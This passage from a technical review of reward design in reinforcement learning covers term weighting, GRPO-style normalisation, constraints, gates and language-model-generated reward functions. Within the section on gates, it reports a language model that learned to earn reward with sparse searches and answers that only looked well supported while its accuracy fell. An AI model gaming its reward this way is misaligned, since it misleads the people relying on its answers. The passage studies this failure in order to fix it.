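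A bonus for each step a robot stays up discourages falling, because a fall ends the episode and the robot loses all its later bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a bonus with a weight of 1 can make a fall reduce the discounted return by as much as 100. The bonus doesn't affect the choice between two gaits that both keep the robot up, because the robot collects the same amount with either.

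Ending the episode when the robot falls can also encourage falling. In the running example, the robot's first clumsy steps average −0.1 each, which comes to about −10 if it keeps going. Falling immediately scores close to zero, which is better. An alive bonus of 0.2 per step raises the average for clumsy steps to +0.1, so staying up becomes the better choice.

Designers can instead penalise the fall itself. *MPC-Injection* subtracts 10 when an episode ends in a fall. *Bridging the Gap* uses a weight of −200 for two humanoid robots, which cancels the reward from 200 steps of perfect linear-velocity tracking.

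### Letting a language model set the weights

Language models can do some of this balancing. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, built a system called ERFSL that first writes the reward terms, then sets their weights. They tested it in a simulation where mobile agents collect data from nodes. The agents had to avoid collisions, stay inside a border, reach nodes before their data overflowed, and save energy.

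ERFSL uses a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to write one reward term for each requirement. The model gets a description of the task but no example rewards. ERFSL tests each term separately, and if one fails, it uses a prompt called the *reward critic* to have the model list possible causes, check the code and rewrite the term. One round of feedback was enough to correct each term.

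The researchers also planted an error by turning the collision penalty into a reward, and the critic found it. When they gave the same model the whole reward function at once, in the style of Eureka, it only adjusted the weights, even after they told it that the code contained errors.

To choose starting weights, the model estimates the typical size of each term and picks weights that bring the weighted terms to a similar scale. It produces five sets of weights, the first as a starting point and the other four as variations on it. In the plotted example, two of the five sets met all the requirements immediately, one favouring prompt service and the other low energy use.

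If the system needs to search further, it trains with all five sets and has the model briefly summarise the training logs. The model then proposes changes to individual weights, naming the set to start from and whether to raise, lower or fine-tune the weight. It combines promising changes into five new sets. The researchers borrowed the terms *mutation* and *crossover* from genetic algorithms, but the model chooses the changes based on the results rather than at random.

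The table gives the average number of search iterations before the weights met the requirements, with the standard deviation over five repetitions.

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without log summaries | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.40 ± 0.49 | – | – |
| Not balanced | 1.20 ± 0.75 | 1.60 ± 1.02 | 1.80 ± 1.17 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.20 ± 1.46 | 6.40 ± 1.86 | 8.60 ± 1.74 |

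An average of 0.40 with that spread means three of the five repetitions needed no search and two needed one iteration. Balancing therefore shortened the search by about one iteration, which is useful, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five repetitions on one task. Without balancing, the ratios between weights differed from the balanced ones by up to a factor of 50.

The search from a weight 500 times too large is more impressive. GPT-4o began by changing weights by a factor of five, took larger steps when that proved too slow, and took smaller ones once the overflows decreased. Undoing the error at a constant factor of five would take about four steps, so 5.2 iterations is close to what one could expect. Each iteration tries five sets of weights, though, so the search still tried about 26 sets. A Eureka-style search with five candidates per iteration needed many more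 iterations, because it made small, random changes and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the one on energy.

Equal contributions are only a starting point because a designer may care much more about collisions than energy. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, could run the search but could not reliably do the initial balancing.

### Summed rewards in language model training

Developers who train language models with several rewards face the same problem of scale, with an added complication. A common training method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

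advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute the advantage from the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how normalizing summed rewards within each group can hide differences. Suppose each group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. Both groups produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, although the better response in the second group earned both rewards instead of one.

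Their method normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Each A is the normalised score on one reward. With equal weights of 1, the group with totals of 0 and 1 still gets advantages of ±0.71, but the group with totals of 0 and 2 gets ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

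With equal weights, separate normalisation cannot distinguish between three responses that each satisfy exactly one of the two rewards, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it can. Each response's two normalised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they sum to zero.

Normalising each reward separately does deal with differences in scale. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had proposed much the same method the year before. It proved that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

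They saw the consequences when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether, which earned a readability score of 0.99 on one example. A separate language model rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when training normalised the two scores separately.

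*Two is better than one* (2026) measured the imbalance directly in another training task. When the researchers summed two rewards before normalising, one reward's influence on the model's updates was 10 to 20 times weaker than the other's. Normalising each reward separately made their influence roughly equal. Other papers have since adopted the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for models that use a search engine and *Decomposer* (2026) for turning written music into computer programs.

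GDPO's gains over GRPO vary. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO made little difference to code written by three of four models. The table shows the average percentage of programs that passed all tests on four benchmarks.

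| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method, keeps the summed reward as it is and changes only the divisor. In ordinary GRPO, a reward with a large scale can determine almost all of the divisor. In an example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO bases the divisor on the correlations between rewards, so their scales no longer affect it. All responses in a group share the same divisor, so the designer's weights still determine how much of a gain in one reward offsets a loss in another within the group.

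Normalising each reward separately changes those exchange rates from prompt to prompt. If only one of 16 responses satisfies a yes-or-no reward, its advantage on that reward is nearly four times what it would be if half of them had satisfied it. This may help with rare successes, but it can also magnify trivial differences.

Normalising the sum can magnify them too. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them and dropped out of the comparison. If the prediction score s is then the main thing that varies, its weight w cancels:

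(ws − w × average of s) / (w × standard deviation of s) = (s − average of s) / standard deviation of s

When the prediction reward was weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents became almost perfect at predicting their surroundings, but their success rate fell to 0% or 1%. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

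The same change failed in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, where models trained without dividing by the standard deviation never learned the required format. The two results probably differ because the small reward was harmful in one task and necessary in the other. The division amplifies a small reward whenever the larger ones don't vary, whether or not the designer wants that.

Even when rewards are normalised separately, weights may have less effect than expected if one aim is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was easier than getting them right. Under either method, halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by no more than about one percentage point. Only cutting the weight to a quarter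 had a clear effect.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that normalising rewards separately still weights them, so conflicting aims keep pulling the same update in different directions. It proposes combining policies instead of rewards.

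## Constraints, gates and other ways to combine objectives

Weights set exchange rates between objectives, but designers often know a limit rather than an exchange rate. For example, a designer may know that a robot must finish its course on one battery charge, but not how much energy an extra metre per second is worth. Several alternatives to a fixed weighted sum let designers specify limits, priorities or conditions, although most of them still compute a weighted sum at some point in training.

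### Constraints

In constrained training, the designer chooses one objective to maximise and sets a limit on each of the others. For the four policies in the previous section, the goal might be to maximise speed while keeping energy use at or below 2.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a single reward, so a common approach rewrites the problem as

L = speed − λ(energy − 2)

This expression is the *Lagrangian*. The *multiplier* λ (lambda) acts as a weight on energy, and it adjusts itself during training. After each round, the program measures the current policy's energy use and updates the multiplier:

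λ ← max(0, λ + η(energy − 2))

Here η (eta) is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays under it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and training finds the best policy in every round. The fast policy scores highest at first and uses 4 units of energy, so λ rises to 0.2 and then to 0.4. At 0.4 the middle policy scores highest and uses exactly 2 units, so λ stops changing. It has settled in the right range, between 0.25 and 0.5, without the designer having to work out that range.

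Like a fixed weight, this method cannot select some policies. If the middle policy reaches a speed of only 1.2, no value of the multiplier λ selects it. Instead, λ eventually cycles through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The robot uses the fast policy in one round out of three and the slow policy in the other two, so it meets the limit only on average.

The designer also has to know what limit to set. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is hard to predict how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters.

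### Using another policy as the limit

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, avoid choosing a number by using a second policy's performance as the limit. They separate the task reward J, such as whether a robot arm opened a cabinet, from the heuristic reward H, which contains the denser terms that guide learning. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. The heuristic policy π_H learns from H alone. The main policy π solves this problem:

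maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The main policy may use the heuristic terms, but it has to do the task at least as well as a policy that learned only from them. Turning the constraint into a Lagrangian adds α(J(π) − J(π_H)) to the objective. The main policy can't change J(π_H), so in practice it trains on

(1 + α)J + H

and the multiplier α follows the same kind of update as λ:

α ← max(0, α − η(J(π) − J(π_H)))

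If the main policy succeeds in 60% of attempts and the heuristic policy in 70%, α rises, which gives the task reward more weight. Once the main policy outperforms the heuristic policy, α falls again. Each policy collects half the training data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more simulated experience than ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristic rewards, and trained each method five times. HEPO had a 62% chance of outperforming a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. A fixed weighted sum of J and H did slightly worse than H alone, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the right weight varies too much between tasks.

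They also tested *potential-based shaping*, which rewards the change in a heuristic score from one step to the next. It provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but it did no better than training on the task reward alone. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy more easily.

In another experiment, twelve graduate students quickly wrote heuristic rewards for the cabinet task. The researchers trained policies on each reward and scored them on a scale where 1 matches a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94 and training on the heuristic reward alone scored 0.44. HEPO was significantly better for nine of the twelve rewards. Some students had chosen poor weights, and two had given the distance term the wrong sign, so it rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

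The constraint offers little protection against a reward that bad. If the heuristic policy almost never opens the cabinet, the main policy can meet the constraint easily, α falls to zero, and training continues on J + H. Some of HEPO's advantage may therefore come from including the task reward. The student experiment can't separate this effect from the constraint's, because its summary compares HEPO with H alone and two shaping methods, but not with J + H.

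HEPO is also not guaranteed to reach the best policy. It keeps two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues expect to limit its use with large language models.

### Thresholds and priority orders

A strict priority order ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. This can produce a useless robot. If avoiding collisions comes first and speed second, the robot will stand still, because no gain in speed can make up for even one extra collision in a million steps.

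*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* gives each high-priority objective a level that is good enough. Suppose the designer of the running example accepts any gait with at most 0.015 collisions per step and then prefers the fastest. The brisk gait, with 0.02 collisions per step, exceeds this limit. Standing still and the careful gait, with 0.01, both meet it, so the designer chooses the careful gait because it is faster. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.02, the brisk gait becomes the choice. Some versions add *slack*, which lets a policy fall slightly short on a higher-priority objective to do better on a lower-priority one.

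This rule compares outcomes directly, so it can choose policies that are not optimal under any weight. With an energy threshold of 2, it chooses the middle policy even when that policy's speed is only 1.2. Dornheim's gTLO builds on this kind of rule.

The drawback is the sharp cutoff. A gait with 0.0151 collisions per step fails the threshold of 0.015 no matter how fast it is, while one with 0.0149 passes and gets no credit for becoming safer. As with constraints, the designer needs to know roughly what is achievable before choosing thresholds.

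### Gates

A *gate* multiplies a secondary reward by a measure of success on the main task, so the secondary reward is small or zero until the main task goes well. In the running example, a robot that stands still earns 0.5 for uprightness. Multiplying the uprightness reward by speed would cut that to zero. But the robot's clumsy first steps would still score −0.38 because the penalties for power and collisions would apply, so standing still would score higher than starting to walk.

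In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) used a gate to fix a language model that had learned to earn reward without answering correctly. The 4-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. Its main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of its answer matched the correct one. A second term rewarded answers that the retrieved text supported. Three penalties covered the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

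Verma first added these five terms with fixed weights. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to search sparingly and produce answers that looked well supported, which was easier than answering correctly. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with answers running past the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

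The new reward was

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (the other four terms)

The gate is F1 × sigmoid(F1), where the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function. The gate equals 0.73 when F1 is 1, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0 for a completely wrong answer, which therefore no longer earns any reward for looking well supported.

This stopped the model from gaining reward as it became less accurate. When Verma later removed only the gate, training did not collapse, but the results were worse. Replacing the gate with a constant, which makes the reward another weighted sum, gave the worst result of the four changes to the reward's structure or training method. Training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, and the model made far more searches than it needed.

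The size of the improvement is less certain. Two evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. That model also used a separate technique to keep its answers varied during training.

The gate also covers the penalties, so a wrong answer after ten repeated searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. For tasks with many steps, such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends always applying the rewards for valid formatting and the penalties for unsafe or repetitive actions. Only rewards for refinements such as efficiency should depend on success or verified progress.

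### Why a gate failed in another study

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, found that a gated reward performed worst of three. They trained language models to write programs that pass a set of tests and also follow instructions, such as using exactly one loop. Let f be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and let d be the share of instructions it follows. Their default reward was

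r = f + d + 2fd

The last part is a bonus for doing both. The gated version was

r = f × (1 + d + 2b)

where b is 1 if the program follows every instruction and 0 otherwise. The table works out both rewards for four kinds of program.

| Program | Default reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, follows every instruction | 4 | 4 |
| Passes the tests, follows half | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fails the tests, follows every instruction | 1 | 0 |
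| Fails the tests, follows half | 0.5 | 0 |

A third version kept the default formula but replaced the middle d with b. The gated version did worst with both models Huang and colleagues tried. They attribute this to sparse feedback early in training, since a program that fails its tests gets no reward for following instructions.

The paper shows this comparison only as training curves of reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's outputs are). The gated formula gives the same partly compliant program a lower reward, so if each reward curve uses its own formula, part of the gap comes from the difference in formulas.

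The two gates also work differently. Verma's opens gradually and never blocks F1, so a half-right answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one. Huang and colleagues' gate is either open or shut, and shutting it removes the entire reward. This matters because they trained with GRPO, comparing eight programs per problem. If all eight fail, the gated reward is zero for each, so the model learns nothing from that problem, while the default reward is still higher for programs that followed more instructions.

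If a model passes the tests 10% of the time, all eight programs will fail on about 43% of problems. At a pass rate of 50%, all eight will fail on less than 0.5% of problems. Verma similarly warns that a gate can shut off learning when the model almost never succeeds, and suggests first training the model on examples or giving partial credit.

But sparse feedback may not fully explain the result. On a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built from their generated problems, the two models passed the tests on 58% to 73% of problems before training, depending on the model and the number of instructions. The gate was therefore probably shut for only a minority of hard problems.

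The purpose of the gated terms may matter more. Verma's secondary terms reward signs of careful research, which a model can produce without finding the answer. In the coding study, following instructions is one of the two skills the researchers want, and a program checks it directly. The model can still learn from code that fails but follows the instructions, so withholding credit for following them wastes information.

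The two studies also compared their gates with different alternatives. Verma's gate beat a plain sum. Huang and colleagues' gate lost to a sum with a large joint bonus, which already acts partly like a gate because a program that follows every instruction but fails its tests earns only 1 point out of 4. Both results would make sense if models learn best when each useful skill earns some credit but most of the reward requires success at the main task. A more direct test would be to retrain the coding models with a gate that opens in proportion to the share of tests passed.

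### Training in stages

Staged training keeps the weighted sum but starts with only some of its terms. The gradual phasing-in of penalties for the Solo12 and ANYmal robots is one form of this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* instead makes a single switch. Its reward has two parts:

r = base + w × auxiliary

The reward has a base part, which contains the terms that help the robot learn the task, and an auxiliary part, which describes how the robot should behave while doing the task. The policy trains first on the base part alone and then on the full reward.

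The program monitors the policy's training loss, which falls as the predicted return of the actions the policy chooses rises. The second stage begins once the loss has stayed below a threshold for 20 steps in a row. The program stores each experience with both its base reward and its full reward, so the second stage can reuse data from the first.

The experiments compared staged training with ordinary training on 15 standard control tasks with an added penalty for large actions, using two training algorithms, SAC and TD3, and four runs per setting. Staged training matched or outperformed ordinary training in almost every case. It helped most when the penalty made the task harder to learn. On tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run, ordinary training sometimes failed completely, and the policy earned most of its reward by keeping its actions small.

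Staging made little difference to balancing a pole on a cart, where small actions also help with the task. It didn't help with tasks the policy couldn't learn from the base reward alone.

For a simulated mobile robot, the base reward covered reaching the goal and progressing along a path, and the auxiliary terms covered gentle acceleration, a target speed and staying near the planned path. The researchers tried eight values of the weight w from 0 to 1. Both staged versions outperformed their ordinary counterparts on every measure, and the version based on SAC kept a high success rate at every weight.

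Staging changes which policies the robot discovers, but the full reward still determines which policy scores best. If standing still has the highest total, the second stage favors unlearning the task. The switch between stages also needs tuning, and the researchers used a loss threshold of −50 for the control tasks and −10 or −20 for the mobile robot, depending on the algorithm. Reusing the first stage's data requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by earlier policies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which many robotics researchers use, is not designed for this.

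### A separate value estimate for each term

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. The algorithm then checks whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. When the reward is a weighted sum of terms, one critic normally predicts the total return.

The critic may miss a change in a small term of that total. Suppose the expected return is 100, and a penalty for slipping feet accounts for 0.5 of it. A 1% error in the critic's prediction is then twice as large as the whole slipping penalty.

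Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by giving the critic a separate output for each of their 20 reward terms. Each output learns to predict the future return from its own term, and the algorithm adds the predictions together:

V = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₂₀

One reward for humanoid walking combines a balance term, based on the forces acting on the robot, with terms for foot placement, smooth movement and following commands. The trained policy let a full-sized humanoid walk along a path 25 centimetres wide without cameras or other sensors that detect the terrain.

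Training a separate critic for each reward term doesn't change which policy is best. The return from a sum of rewards equals the sum of their separate returns, so perfect separate critics would give the same total as a perfect single critic. Any benefit comes from more accurate predictions during training, and the designer still has to choose the weights.

A designer can also use a separate critic for each group of reward terms. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three for a camera-guided walking humanoid, one for the task, one for safe foot placement and one for natural-looking movement. The robot walked 1.3 kilometres outdoors in 40 minutes without a misstep or a reset. None of the six reduced versions of the system changes the number of critics, so the results don't show how much the separate critics contributed.

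Abdolmaleki and colleagues go further and replace the weights as well. For each objective k, their method trains a critic and uses it to shift the current policy toward actions that score well on that objective alone. The shifted policy is

q_k(action) ∝ π_old(action) × exp(Q_k(action) / η_k)

Q_k is the predicted return on objective k, and here η_k controls how strongly the policy shifts. The designer sets a limit ε_k on how far each objective may move the policy, and the algorithm computes η_k from that limit. It then trains one policy to match all the shifted versions as closely as possible.

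The units of each reward no longer matter. Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one objective favours the first action. With a limit of about 0.11, that objective raises the first action's probability to 73%, whether the predicted returns differ by 1 or by 100. A larger limit gives the objective more influence, and a limit of zero gives it none.

As with normalised rewards, this can magnify trivial differences, because the algorithm can use the full limit even when two actions are almost equally good. The limits control how much each objective influences learning, but they don't guarantee any particular speed or energy use in the finished policy.

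### Learning a set of policies

All these methods produce one main policy, so the designer has to state a preference before seeing the options. Another approach trains policies across the Pareto front and lets the designer choose afterwards. *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that build a set of policies, by training with many weights or in parallel, from methods that train one adaptable policy. An adaptable policy takes the designer's preferences as an extra input, so the same network can produce a fast walk or an energy-saving one.

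Researchers often compare such sets by *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the set matches or beats. With two objectives, it is an area. In the four-policy example, measured from a reference point with a speed of 0 and an energy use of 5, the slow and fast policies together cover an area of 5. Adding the middle policy at a speed of 1.5 raises the area to 6, and adding it at a speed of 1.2 raises it to 5.4. Hypervolume therefore counts policies that no weight would select.

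Even when a method searches for a whole front, an objective that gives feedback at every step can dominate training over one that gives feedback only at the end of an episode. Van der Knaap and colleagues studied this in simulated robot tasks by withholding one reward until the end of each episode. Their method trains a network to divide the delayed total into estimated rewards for each step. It also penalises the policy for responding differently to mirror-image situations, since a symmetrical robot should move its left leg much as it moves its right.

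The method more than doubled the hypervolume achieved with the delayed reward. It also beat training with the true step-by-step rewards by up to 32%. Recovering the missing feedback can't explain that second gain, so some of the improvement probably came from the symmetry penalty or from estimated rewards that were easier to learn from than the true ones.

The main drawback is the number of policies to train. Shafiee and colleagues tried three weights for each of three aims. Trying every combination of three weights for the fourteen terms in Yang and colleagues' reward would take almost 4.8 million training runs.

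## How generated reward functions gather redundant terms

4.8 million training runs are too many to run in practice, so a search has to be selective about which reward functions it tries. Eureka uses a language model to write a reward function as code and revise it based on how the trained policy performed. This loop of proposing, training, evaluating and revising is an example of *iterative reward design*. One Eureka search takes at most 80 training runs, none of which tests whether a given term is needed.

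### One iteration of Eureka

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, using GPT-4 to write the rewards in the main experiments. The prompt contains a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. It also includes general advice, such as passing scores through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range. It does not include the benchmark's own reward function.

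GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions from this prompt, each independently of the others. Each candidate has to return the total reward and the value of each term. Some candidates crashed, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka trains one policy on each working candidate and measures the task metric, which for the humanoid is forward speed. For the candidate with the highest score in each round, it lists the value of each term at regular points during training, with the term's maximum, mean and minimum. It lists the same figures for the task metric and episode length. Ma and colleagues call this list *reward reflection*.

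GPT-4 then gets the list, the winner's code and some advice on reading the numbers. Under this advice, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if the policy almost never succeeds. It should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding any term whose value hardly changes during training, and it should rescale any term that is much larger than the others. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions and the next round begins. After five rounds, Eureka returns the reward function with the highest score so far.

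One published revision for the humanoid shows what can happen to a term that looks idle. The winning reward was

exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The log for this reward included the following values.

| Logged value | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term, exp(v) | 1.05 | 204.21 |
| Posture term, exp(h) | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| Task metric | −0.05 | 3.67 |

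GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little impact on learning because its value had barely moved. It kept the term anyway, rescaled both terms and added a third:

exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5)

Here ‖a‖ is the overall size of the motor commands, so the new term penalises effort. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, and the reward grew from two terms to three.

The posture term still had little influence on the reward after rescaling. The averages in the log correspond to torso heights between about 1.11 and 1.20 metres. Raising the torso from the lowest of these heights to the highest adds only about 0.01 to the new reward, while speeding up from 5 to 6 metres per second adds 0.60.

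### Why idle terms survive

Eureka selects reward functions by the task metric alone. A reward with three terms has no advantage over one with nine if both lead to the same score, and if the longer one scores slightly higher by luck, Eureka selects it.

Luck matters because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. In another published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and the score counts consecutive successes. The first winner had a single term, for matching the target orientation, and scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the next winner scored 10.43. The penalty was

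exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise

where ω (omega) is the object's spin in radians per second. This formula has a mistake in it. The penalty is 0.37 at a spin of 5.1, but only 0.007 at 5.5 and 0.00005 at 6, so it almost disappears at the high speeds it was meant to discourage.

That penalty probably did not cause the 1.14 rise in score. In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the same task on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.34 between runs that differed only in their random seed. This spread is called *seed noise*. Eureka also reports the best of up to 16 runs in each round, which favours lucky runs.

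Eureka gives GPT-4 the code of the latest winning reward to improve, so a term in that code stays unless GPT-4 specifically removes it. To save space, the prompt includes only that reward and its log, so GPT-4 has no record of whether an earlier version without the term did just as well.

The log is a poor guide to which terms matter because it records each term's size, not its effect. In the first round of the hand task, the orientation term rose to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and was 0.32 at the last. Over the same period, the score rose from 0.83 to 8.83. The rule about unchanging values would make this term a candidate for removal, but it was the only term in the reward, so all the learning came from it. Its average stayed flat because the simulator sets a new target after every success, so a skilled hand keeps starting again from a poor match.

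Generated code sometimes adds a term to the total reward but leaves it out of the list of values to report. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes URDP, another system that has a language model write rewards. In one of its rewards for the hand task, the unreported term is a bonus of 100 for reaching the target. In one for the humanoid, it is a penalty for falling.

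### Generators that combine or remove terms

Later systems changed how the language model's drafts turn into new candidates, and several of these changes make it easier to add a term. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such system, R\*, which extends Eureka. A quarter of each batch comes from *crossover*, in which the program takes a term from one stored reward function and inserts it into another without asking a language model whether the two fit together. R\* then adjusts the numbers in each reward function to agree with preferences between short stretches of behaviour. This could shrink the weight on a useless new term, but the term would stay in the code.

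Chang and colleagues' system, R²E, divides the work among three prompts. The Explorer proposes terms unlike those in the best rewards so far, the Evolver merges terms from two good rewards, and the Guardian smooths and rescales the current best one. None is described as deleting a term. All three prompts draw their examples from a pool of the five best rewards found so far, and a new reward replaces the worst of these if it scores higher. On six tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where the benchmark's hand-written rewards score 1. The added terms may well be useful, then, but there is no way to tell which ones are without removing them one at a time.

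*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes deletion a more explicit option. It arranges reward functions in a tree, where each one branches off from the reward it revises. The search favours branches that have scored well, but also tries rarely visited ones. Each revision follows one of five kinds of instruction. One is to change the reward's structure, such as by adding or removing a term, and a separate one is to change the weights. Another is to combine useful terms from several high-scoring rewards, which can make the reward longer. The search still ranks the results by task score and does not favour shorter rewards.

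LIMEN, another system that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, protects short programs in a different way. It searches for a reward function together with the observations the policy receives, sorts the results by the number of observations and the complexity of the program, and keeps only the best in each category. A ten-line program that succeeds 80% of the time can therefore survive alongside a forty-line program that succeeds 81% of the time, and either can be the starting point for the next candidate. This keeps simple programs available but doesn't remove terms from the complicated ones.

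URDP's prompt recommends removing some terms, but it scores them by how common they are among the candidates in the current batch, not by how they affect the trained policy.

### Counting terms in published code

If generated rewards steadily accumulate terms, the number of terms should rise each round. Few papers print consecutive versions of the same reward, but the paper by Ma and colleagues and the URDP paper together contain nine such sequences. The table counts as a term every part of the reward that scores some aspect of behaviour, whether the code adds it, multiplies by it or uses it to override the total.

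| Sequence | Rounds shown | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, robot hand | 1–2 | 1, 2 |
| Eureka, humanoid | 2–3 | 2, 3 |
| Eureka with human comments, humanoid | 1–4 | 4, 7, 9, 9 |
| Eureka starting from a human reward, kettle | first revision | 3, 3 |
| Eureka starting from a human reward, catching | first revision | 2, 2 |
| Eureka as rerun for URDP, robot hand | 2–5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Eureka as rerun for URDP, humanoid | 1–4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
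| URDP, robot hand | 1–2 | 3, 2 |
| URDP, humanoid | 1–2 | 2, 2 |

Three sequences grow, five stay the same and one shrinks. These examples don't suggest that growth is the rule, but they aren't a fair sample because the researchers chose them to illustrate other points. Ma and colleagues wanted to show GPT-4 making targeted changes, while the URDP paper uses its Eureka examples to show a search getting stuck. Eureka can also drop terms. Just before the humanoid revision described above, GPT-4 discarded one because its logged value was always zero.

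The largest increase came when a person gave the feedback. In this experiment GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the person watched the result and commented on it instead of sending the log. The humanoid first moved in squat jumps, so GPT-4 added three terms, for alternating the legs, keeping the feet on the ground and staying upright. The humanoid then waddled with its torso low, and GPT-4 added two terms for height. When the humanoid began hopping on one foot, GPT-4 added two more terms but dropped both height terms, and the person had to ask for one of the height terms back.

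At least one of these terms probably did nothing from the start. The penalty for lifting both feet is supposed to count feet that are off the ground, but it reads the wrong two positions in the list of observations. According to the simulator code in the same paper, those positions hold forces in two of the robot's joints, and the foot sensor readings come 21 places later. The penalty therefore checks whether the joint forces are exactly zero, which has almost nothing to do with jumping. GPT-4 introduced this term in the second round and copied it unchanged into the third and fourth.

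It is easier to document that reward terms persist than that they accumulate. The URDP paper by Yang and colleagues ran Eureka with a different language model, DeepSeek-V3, and found that scores fell during the search on 23% of one benchmark's tasks. In three-quarters of those cases, the model had changed only numbers in the reward function and kept the same terms.

Their humanoid example shows how much damage this can do. The reward had two terms:

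k × v + exp(−c × |v − average v|)

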